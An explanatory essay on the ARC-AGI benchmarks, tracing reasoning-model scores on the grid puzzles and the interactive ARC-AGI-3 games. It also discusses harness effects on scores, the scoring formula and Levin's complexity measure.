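ARC Prize plans to announce the final results of the 2026 contests on December 4. One contest again uses ARC-AGI-2, with a target of 85 percent on the private set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* says this is the contest's last year, so the top entry will receive the grand prize even if it misses the target.

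The other contest uses the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The three leading open-source entries as of June 30, named by ARC Prize (2026), all use general language models that can also take in images, with 27 or 31 billion weights, rather than tiny networks or hand-written languages. In the winning entry, by Tufa Labs, the model examines each game by writing and running its own Python code. The team found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images. The designer of the third-placed entry built extra machinery for proposing and comparing moves, but the entry's best run had all of it switched off.

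These are the teams' own accounts, not controlled experiments. If the accounts are right, much of the knowledge that contestants once wrote by hand now comes from the general training of the models they start with.

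## What reasoning models scored on the grid puzzles

Commercial language models have many uses, unlike the contest solvers, so a high score from one of them may be better evidence of a general ability to learn. ARC Prize sends these models each grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour, and they write the output grid in the same form.

### Base models

Companies scaled up base models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, according to Chollet and colleagues, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely improved. GPT-3 had scored zero in 2020. Their report on the 2024 contest lists scores on the semi-private puzzles of 5 percent for GPT-4o, 4.5 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 14 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model had only one try per puzzle, and a second try might have raised these scores a little.

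The next generation of base models did no better. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, reports that xAI's Grok 3 scored 5.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4 percent. Both scored zero on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons before it answers, scored 16.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at a low reasoning setting. In 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* still described the latest base models as poor at ARC-AGI-1 but gave no scores for them.

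Reasoning did not help much at first. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 18 percent on the semi-private puzzles in 2024. It scored 21 percent on the public evaluation puzzles, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The o3 preview

In December 2024, OpenAI had ARC Prize test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3. OpenAI specified two settings, one with 6 samples per puzzle and the other with 1,024. Each sample is a separate chain of thought that ends in an answer, and a vote or another form of consensus decides the final answer. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

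| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public evaluation puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Estimated cost per semi-private puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |

Using about 170 times as much computation roughly halved the share of puzzles the model got wrong. Even with six samples, the model did much better on the public puzzles than the average internet worker in LeGris and colleagues' study, who solved 60 percent in two tries. It scored lower than the two people who first tried the private puzzles, who solved 97 and 98 percent.

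The cost estimates have changed twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original figure as $6,677 for the six-sample run on the public puzzles, or about $17 per puzzle. The cost of the larger run was not disclosed. In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing the estimates on the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. This raised them tenfold, to about $200 per semi-private puzzle for the six-sample run and $20,000 for the larger one. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, which produced the figures in the table.

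The number of tokens was the same throughout, so any claim about falling costs depends on the price used. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell 390-fold in a year, from about $4,500 per puzzle for the o3 preview to about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5 percent. They attribute most of the saving to running fewer samples in parallel. With the March estimate, the fall would be about 1,700-fold.

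OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, or about 300. The rules allowed this, and contest teams train on those puzzles too. But ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had contributed.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said the released model could take in images, had less test-time compute available, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles, although ARC Prize thought it had probably been exposed to some of them indirectly.

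The released o3 scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium. At the high setting, it initially answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier. By June, ARC Prize had a high-setting score of 60.8 percent, at a cost of about $0.50 per puzzle.

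Too many things changed between the two versions to say why the released model scored lower. But the released model, which was not trained directly on the puzzles, still scored more than ten times as high as GPT-4o. Training on those 300 puzzles therefore can't explain most of the improvement over base models, unless the released model's indirect exposure to them had the same effect.

### How a reasoning model solves a puzzle

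In the puzzle with pink rectangles, a reasoning model might first write that yellow fills the hole in the largest rectangle. It would then apply this rule to the second demonstration, find that it leaves one hole unfilled, and change the rule to cover every hole. It would start on the test input only after the rule fit both demonstrations. A base model has to begin the output grid almost immediately, so a bad first guess usually ends up in the answer.

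Published chains of thought show this kind of self-correction. Chollet and colleagues quote one in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that a solution breaks one of the puzzle's requirements, then writes "I need to re-examine the box configuration". QwQ 32B, a smaller model, generates the hypothesis that each input row appears three times in the output, then identifies a row that may not fit.

This is less reliable than checking by running code, as Greenblatt's software did, because a model can make mistakes when it applies a rule in writing.

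Models also vary greatly in how much reasoning they write. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. When ARC Prize analysed the released o3, the answers that took longest were more likely to be wrong, presumably because harder puzzles took the model longer.

### Search or training

Chollet attributed the o3 result to the model's ability to search. He thinks of a base model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of these programs and runs it. Such a model can have a huge repertoire and still fail on a simple new puzzle, because it cannot combine its stored programs into one that fits.

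He suggested that o3 overcomes this by searching through possible chains of thought, each of which works like a program written in ordinary language. A second model might judge which ones look promising. He compared the process to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, which explores many sequences of moves before choosing one. He acknowledged that this was speculation, since outsiders did not know how o3 worked.

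Some evidence supports the view that computation at test time matters. Greenblatt's method raised GPT-4o's score from 5 to 43 percent without changing the model's weights, and the released o3 did better at each higher reasoning setting. But the token counts do not fit very well with Chollet's explanation that o3 used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle because it explored an enormous number of paths. On the semi-private puzzles, o3 averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the expensive run seems to have consisted of many more attempts of the same average length, and six attempts were already enough for 75.7 percent. If o3 was searching, most of the useful search probably took place inside a single chain of thought, where the model tried an idea, gave it up and tried another.

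The alternative explanation is that further training supplied skills that base models lacked. These could include keeping track of a grid written as numbers, testing a guess against an example, and recognising the kinds of rule that puzzle designers favour. This would explain why o1-preview reasoned at length but did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public puzzles. In June 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's updated R1 model scored 21.2 percent on ARC-AGI-1 while o3 scored 60.8 percent, although both reason before answering. Time to think cannot fully explain such a large gap, though it could also come from search methods that OpenAI has not disclosed.

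ARC Prize has moved partway toward this explanation. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a domain when the base model knows enough about it and training can use exact feedback on whether answers are correct. On this account, language models still depend on task-specific training, but that training now covers chains of reasoning as well as answers. With enough practice on similar puzzles, a model may hardly need to adapt to a new one. In 2024, Chollet credited o3 with adapting to tasks it had never encountered. Both statements can be true because the newer one is mainly about later models, but they give very different reasons for a high score.

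*ARC-AGI-3* cites as evidence that reasoning models have advanced where knowledge is plentiful and answers are easy to check, such as in mathematics and programming contests and on the grid puzzles. This fits the training explanation, but it doesn't rule out search, because a model that searches also needs a way to recognise a good answer. The paper overstates the contrast with people when it says that human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge. Players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment became about eleven times slower when a game no longer looked familiar.

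Search and training may also be parts of the same explanation, because training can teach a model how to search. Base models' low scores suggest that language models that answer directly can hardly score well without reasoning at test time, but o1-preview's result suggests that such reasoning isn't enough.

The scores alone are not enough to determine what the models learned in training. They may have learned a general method of proposing and checking rules that works equally well on unfamiliar material, which would be a compact capacity even though it took a lot of training to acquire. Or they may have learned thousands of habits that suit grids, code and mathematics, as the prior-skill view would predict. In that case, the improvement would largely count as higher priors and lower generalization difficulty in Chollet's formula, so a model could solve many more puzzles without being more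 intelligent by his definition.

### From 3 to 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2

Reasoning models at first did poorly on ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5 percent as noise. Eighteen months later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models above 90 percent. All the scores below are for the semi-private puzzles and appear in ARC Prize's reports or on its leaderboard, so none relies only on a company's testing of its own model.

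| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 (medium) | 3.0% |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside Poetiq's software | 54% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
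| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

For the last three rows, ARC Prize gives one score for each family of related models, such as Astra and Sol in GPT-6.2. The set has 120 puzzles, so each puzzle counts for about 0.8 percentage points, and the scores of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 differ by one puzzle. Google's and Anthropic's best models were two or three puzzles behind in November. By February, models had passed the average human tester, who scored 60 percent.

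For its entry, the startup Poetiq wrote a harness, which is software that manages a model's inputs and outputs. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the model writes code to solve the puzzle, and the software runs the code, checks the result, has errors fixed, and combines several independent runs. Greenblatt used a similar method with GPT-4o, a much weaker model.

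ARC Prize verified that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported a similar improvement for Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle, but this result was self-reported. The harness result shows how much a stock model can gain from repeated checking with code. GPT-5.2 Pro then reached the same score without a harness, and later models scored far higher than both. Chollet and colleagues had expected companies to build general versions of these refinements into their own systems, though companies rarely say whether they have.

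Extra reasoning also makes less difference to the newest models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3 percent at the high setting and 90.4 percent at the maximum. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model solved eight at the maximum setting that it missed at the high setting, but missed three that it had solved at the high setting. On ARC-AGI-1, it scored 97.5 percent at both settings. The released o3, by contrast, gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 between its low and medium settings. Newer models may need less search because they have learned more beforehand, but a model that already solves nine puzzles in ten also has little room to improve, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that the benefit of longer reasoning typically levels off.

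High scores on ARC-AGI-1, the older test, no longer require the largest models. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights according to its name, scored 87.5 percent on it, the same as the o3 preview with 1,024 samples. It scored 42.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 result fits the idea that solving these puzzles takes a compact ability, but Qwen's weights could also store a great deal learned from practice, unlike those of CompressARC, which started each puzzle from random values.

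Vahdati and colleagues took the two- to threefold drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 as evidence of fundamental limits in combining rules. The drop persists in weaker models such as Qwen3.8-27B, but GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so any limit the earlier systems shared does not apply to all language models. Vahdati and colleagues also warned that scores alone cannot distinguish better reasoning from earlier exposure to similar puzzles, a caveat that applies to the recent scores too.

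### Which predictions held

Chollet was right that larger base models would not master the puzzles by themselves. ARC Prize says that the AI industry had strongly encouraged the belief that scaling up pre-training would be enough. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues predicted that every leading system would adopt program synthesis or related forms of test-time search within 12 to 24 months. By June 2025 every major AI company was using long chains of thought, so the prediction came true early if a chain of thought counts as a search.

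Some of Chollet's stronger claims have held up less well. In December 2024 he wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything" and that more computation could not have got these results from GPT-4. But OpenAI had not published a new architecture, and Chollet and colleagues estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85 percent for millions of dollars. Base models also still matter, because reasoning models start from them, and leading contestants in 2026 credited better base models for their gains.

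Chollet also predicted that o3 could score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation. The released version scored 6.5 percent at its high setting, so he was right about that version. ARC Prize then read too much into the low scores. In June 2025 it called them a "common and complete failure" and concluded "very confidently" that AGI still needed new ideas. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 percent eight months later. Google may have had unpublished new ideas, but the model still relied on long chains of thought, the approach that ARC Prize had judged insufficient. In January 2026, a month before that result, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on both grid tests, while matching human efficiency still required new science.

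People who expected general models to solve ARC-AGI-2 with more reasoning training and test-time compute were therefore right about accuracy. Some of them also expected such scaling to lead to AGI, but a test made only of grid puzzles cannot confirm that. In March 2026, a month after Deep Think's result, the best models scored below 1 percent on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, though that gap also closed soon afterward.

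## Measuring learning by interaction: ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 partly to measure how much experience a solver needs, which a score on the grid puzzles can't show. It consists of 135 small video games, and players have to learn by playing what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win.

### What a player sees and does

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reflexes don't help. After each move the player sees the new grid, sometimes after a short animation. Apart from explaining how to reply, the instructions quoted in *ARC-AGI-3* tell a model only, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

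One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. (The games have four-character codes because descriptive names might give hints.) A new player might press a few keys to see which shape moves, notice what happens when it meets another shape, guess where it should go, and plan a route. *ARC-AGI-3* calls these abilities exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The grid puzzles mainly tested modeling, because they gave the solver the observations and the goal.

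Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and players sometimes finish it by luck. In the public game ls20, random moves win the first level once in 355 attempts, well above the designers' general limit of once in 10,000 for a level. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who finished the early levels without understanding them is likely to get stuck.

The designers also checked that the games differ from each other. They asked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. This check is a practical use of program length, the quantity on which Chollet's formula depends.

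Only 25 of the games are public; 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles.

### Why moves are a better measure of experience

In these games a player gets new information only by making a move, so the number of moves limits how much the player can have observed, while a right or wrong answer to a grid puzzle gives no such limit. The games are close to the interactive format Chollet suggested in 2019. ARC Prize's measure, action efficiency, compares the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game with the number people need. It doesn't count reasoning or the use of software tools between moves.

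The number of moves is an imperfect measure of experience, because a player also uses moves to carry out a plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level takes 30 moves for someone who already knows it, and that working out the rules takes a typical person 10 more moves and an agent 20 more. The agent needed twice as much exploration, but its total is only 25 percent higher (50 moves against 40). If someone who knew the level needed only 5 moves, the same difference in exploration would make the agent's total 67 percent higher (25 against 15).

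*ARC-AGI-3* estimates the fewest moves that someone who already knows a level needs to finish it, but the official score doesn't subtract this minimum from the move counts. The score also counts a step along an empty corridor the same as a move that reveals a new rule, whereas Chollet's formula would count only the information relevant to the solution.

### How the score works

For each level that a player finishes, the score is

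(human baseline moves / player's moves)²

A player who needs twice as many moves as the human baseline therefore scores 25 percent on a level, and one who needs ten times as many would score 1 percent. In practice, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, and an unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2, and so on. The overall score is the unweighted average across games.

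Consider an agent that finishes three levels of a five-level game. It matches the baseline on the first and uses twice as many moves on the second and third, so its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The weights of all five levels add up to 15, which gives

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.15

or 15 percent. The rules also limit a game's score to the weighted share of levels finished, here 6/15 or 40 percent, but this agent is well below the limit.

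Published descriptions disagree about several details. *ARC-AGI-3* gives its formula for five levels, although its design rules require at least six and the public games have between six and ten. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses five levels only as an example and weights each level by its number, however many levels a game has. In a six-level game, the agent above would score about 11 percent.

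At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player on each level, partly to reduce the effect of luck. At least one level forced players to make an early choice that could rule out the shortest solution before they could know it. The baseline is now the "upper median" of the players who finished the level, which is the third-best whether four or five finished.

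ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that a very good player would not lose marks overall because of one mediocre level. The paper's formula applies this limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132 percent, but the paper's text and the current rules both set the maximum at 115 percent. A player reaches that maximum by using about 7 percent fewer moves than the baseline.

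Because of the higher limit, an agent can score 100 percent without matching the baseline on every level, contrary to what ARC Prize says. For example, in a five-level game, an agent that scores 1.15 on each of the first four levels could use nearly 20 percent more moves than the baseline on the last level and still score 100 percent.

### How well people do

The claim that people can solve every game means that at least two testers finished each one, the same standard used for ARC-AGI-2. Usually about ten testers tried each game. In ARC Prize's data for the public games, people finished all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten testers finished the game r11l, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 finished it.

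The baseline describes a typical successful player, since people who got stuck on a level don't count towards it. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. A model that scores 60 percent on them has probably done better than most of the people ARC Prize tested at its centre in San Francisco.

The forum commenter momom2 objects that ARC Prize designed the scoring to guarantee high human scores, penalize performance below the human level and hide performance above it. The objection has some merit, because squaring makes moderately inefficient play look poor, and the 115 percent limit makes a player who needs half the baseline moves look almost the same as one who needs 90 percent of them.

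Models scored below 1 percent at launch because they were failing to finish levels, not because the formula uses squaring. ARC Prize stops models at five times the human number of moves, so squaring can cut the score for a finished level to no less than about a fifth of its unsquared value. Without squaring, the best launch score of 0.50 percent would have been at most about 2.5 percent.

### Scores from March to November 2026

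Before the launch, ARC Prize ran a trial contest with three hidden games. The winning program, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 percent in August 2025. It used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the screen, so it wasted fewer moves than random play. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this strategy as exploring as widely as possible in the hope of winning by chance. The general language models tested at launch did much worse on the semi-private games, with 0.50 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and 0.10 for Grok 4.20.

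All the scores in the table are for the semi-private games or come from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't include the harness used for each model.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
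| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | Not stated |
| September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4% | Not stated |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95 percent, the same as Astra's with the Provider Adapter. Some of the other late scores may therefore also come from that harness.

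Even the scores marked "Standard" are not fully comparable. ARC Prize had reworded its instructions to invite models to write notes for their next turn, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, which reported 1.5 percent for that model. This could have helped later models a little. Opus 5's jump is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic has not explained it and The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible cause.

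Many models that are good at the grid puzzles are very bad at the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on the puzzles, at 83.9 percent, but reached 72.4 percent on the games. Part of that difference may come from the harness. Still, having most of the abilities needed for the puzzles is apparently not enough for a game in which a model has to gather its own evidence.

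### What a model remembers between moves

A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to be in what the harness passes back to it on the next turn. Harnesses differ in what they pass back.

In ARC Prize's official setup, now called the Standard harness, the model sees its earlier replies, including any notes it wrote, but not the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that without this reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the model could see at most 42 frames. One public game has a level that takes people about 50 moves, so the harness could drop the start of the level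 before the model reached the end.

OpenAI changed two settings. With retained reasoning, the model keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next. With compaction, software summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting, so it is unclear which mattered more. OpenAI stood to benefit from a better result, but the effect is large and anyone can check it on the public games.

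According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. By September it was reporting both kinds of score. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

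| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the Provider Adapter and effort set to "none" beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points.

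The bottom row is the most informative. If Astra does no private reasoning at this setting, the Provider Adapter has none to retain, so retained reasoning can't explain the increase from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. The most likely explanation is that the model keeps a better record of what it has seen and written. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps with no reasoning it thinks in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, but at low effort it does some of that thinking in private and loses it. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

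Astra has had all the training of a reasoning model and can write out its thoughts over hundreds of turns, so the "none" results don't mean that a base model could play these games.

### A handicap removed or help added

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent could mean that the Standard harness puts models at an unfair disadvantage, or that the Provider Adapter completes part of the task for them. Which explanation is true affects which score better describes Astra's ability to learn.

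ARC Prize has good reason to distrust harnesses, because a person can build the solution into one. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another, the "Human Intelligence Harness", that scores 95.3 percent because its designers put as much human insight into it as they could. In both cases most of the intelligence belongs to the designers, as it did with Deep Blue.

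A team at Duke University built a less extreme harness, which let a model write Python code to look things up in the record of its own moves. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 percent on a version of the game tr87, but the model scored zero on bp35 with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models could perceive the games well enough, since the right strategy let them win, and that harnesses built around familiar games don't work on unfamiliar ones.

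The first conclusion seems right, but these two games are odd evidence for the second. According to the paper, researchers designed such harnesses around three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the rest. If so, tr87 was unfamiliar too, yet the harness helped a great deal there. And bp35 is one of the hardest public games for people, so Opus 4.6 may have failed it for reasons unrelated to the harness.

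Memory tools alone are also not enough. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a harness for general-purpose agents, and gave it memory and the ability to run code. It scored only 5.2 percent on the public games.

Astra's Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games, as far as ARC Prize's description shows. It gives Astra continuous access to its own earlier thinking. ARC Prize says that people and models received identical information, but people could also remember what they had thought on earlier moves. The Provider Adapter result is therefore the fairer comparison with people of how much experience Astra needs to learn a game.

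The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can identify what is worth writing down, a real skill, though not one the human testers had to use. Astra's improvement doesn't come only from better memory features, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in this harness in July and Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, instead compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which exaggerates the improvement by mixing two tests.

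### How Astra plays

ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer per level. ARC Prize now thinks the leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

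This is strong evidence that Astra doesn't win by trying everything. If anything, the baseline overstates human performance, because it leaves out people who never finished the level. But using half as many moves doesn't have to mean that Astra needed half as much experience to learn the game. People also waste moves after they have understood a game, for example by taking a longer route than necessary. ARC Prize paid its testers a bonus for each game they finished, not for finishing in few moves, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes per game. Astra could think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Some of its advantage therefore comes from better planning rather than faster learning, and ARC Prize's figures don't separate the two.

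Astra's notes give some idea of how it learns a game. ARC Prize found that it invents a compact notation for each game. In wa30 it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and the direction the player is facing. In s5i5, where the player extends and rotates coloured mechanisms, the notes list each mechanism's length, where the controls are, and the order in which to use them. Other models also keep notes, but ARC Prize considers Astra's unusually precise.

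ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In the maze game tu93, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for fighting guards and one for predicting patrols. It wrote a fourth program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

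In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) felt vindicated by the notation because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

The notes are consistent with both the compact-capacity and prior-skill views. We would expect a general learning mechanism to build a model of an unfamiliar game, test it and plan with it. But programmers also routinely use coordinates, state variables and small program libraries, and AI companies train their models heavily on programming. Even by keeping familiar pictures and words out of the games, the designers couldn't exclude a way of working that the model had practised on thousands of other problems.

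### How far the result extends

ARC-AGI-3's designers will consider it beaten when a system reaches human-level efficiency across all the private games. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the 55 semi-private games. The 55 fully private games are reserved for the contest, so nobody has reported a score for Astra on them. Since its semi-private score is nearly perfect, a much lower score on the fully private games would be surprising unless information about the semi-private games had leaked.

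ARC Prize says that Astra "clears this bar" for learning how an unfamiliar game works and achieving its goals without instructions. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that. Its reasons are that the games all have the same narrow format, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal that a player can complete, so the player never has to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether systems can improve themselves or produce open-ended innovations.

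## Should computation and search count?

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't depend on how much it computes between moves. Chollet's definition also leaves out computation, because algorithmic complexity measures a program's length and not how long it takes to run. Suppose a puzzle's hidden rule moves a shape nine squares to the right. One learner measures the distance in the first demonstration and finds the rule at once. Another generates every possible program in turn and tries a trillion before one fits. If both started with the same relevant information and needed the same demonstrations, Chollet's formula gives them the same score. If the first learner was quick because it knew more about shapes and distances, it scores lower than the second.

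The formula also puts no time limit on the finished skill. A short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, although no computer could finish the calculation. If the threshold were perfect play, the shortest program that met it would probably be one like this, and nearly all its information would be the rules of the game. By this measure, someone who has just learned the rules already has almost all the information a perfect player needs, and the years of thinking that separate a beginner from a master hardly count.

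Chollet knowingly left computation out of his definition. He lists five other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include: the computation a learner uses to produce a skill, the computation the finished skill uses, the time it takes to learn, energy, and risk. Risk matters for animals because exploring teaches them quickly but can also kill them. He suggests adding penalties for these to the formula, but doesn't say how large they should be. In 2019 he thought that efficient use of information was the most useful thing for researchers to work on, and that it often goes together with saving energy and avoiding risk.

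### Levin's measure

Leonid Levin's version of complexity charges for time as well as length. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives it as

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time)

over all programs p that output x. Suppose two programs produce the same output. One is 20 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion. The other is 45 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps, or about a thousand. Ordinary algorithmic complexity favours the 20-bit program. Levin's measure gives it 20 + 40 = 60 and the longer program 45 + 10 = 55, so the longer one wins.

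The logarithm comes from a method of searching all programs at once, now called Levin search. It divides the available time among the programs and halves a program's share for each extra bit of length. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time, so one that needs 2⁴⁰ steps finishes after the whole search has run for 2⁶⁰ steps. The 45-bit program finishes after 2⁵⁵ steps. At a billion steps per second, the search reaches the end of the 45-bit program in about 14 months and the 20-bit program in about 37 years.

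In Levin's measure, one extra bit of program length counts the same as doubling the running time. If a learner already has ten of the bits it needs, it can find the program about a thousand times faster. Heavy computation also raises the measure only slightly. The larger run of the o3 preview used about 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one, which adds only about 7 bits.

The relative weight given to program length and running time is also a choice. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) shows that one can weight them differently or count memory use. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines a machine's intelligence by its performance across many environments, suggests Levin's measure as a practical replacement for ordinary complexity. It points out that people wouldn't usually call a very short algorithm simple if it took an enormous time to run.

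Levin's measure is computable, unlike ordinary complexity, which removes one of Gurevich's objections to Chollet's formula. His objection about the choice of programming language still applies, since program length is still part of the sum. Levin search is also impractical in its basic form because the constant factors in its running time are huge.

Search also needs a quick way to check each candidate solution, as *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes. The grid puzzles partly provide one, because software can instantly run a candidate program on the demonstrations. But a program that passes may still fail on the test input. When chance affects the result, checking takes longer because one success could be luck.

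### When more thinking is worth it

Psychologists have a related idea called resource rationality, which holds that a good thinker chooses the method that gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes. A rule of thumb that is often right can be better than a calculation that is nearly always right but takes an hour.

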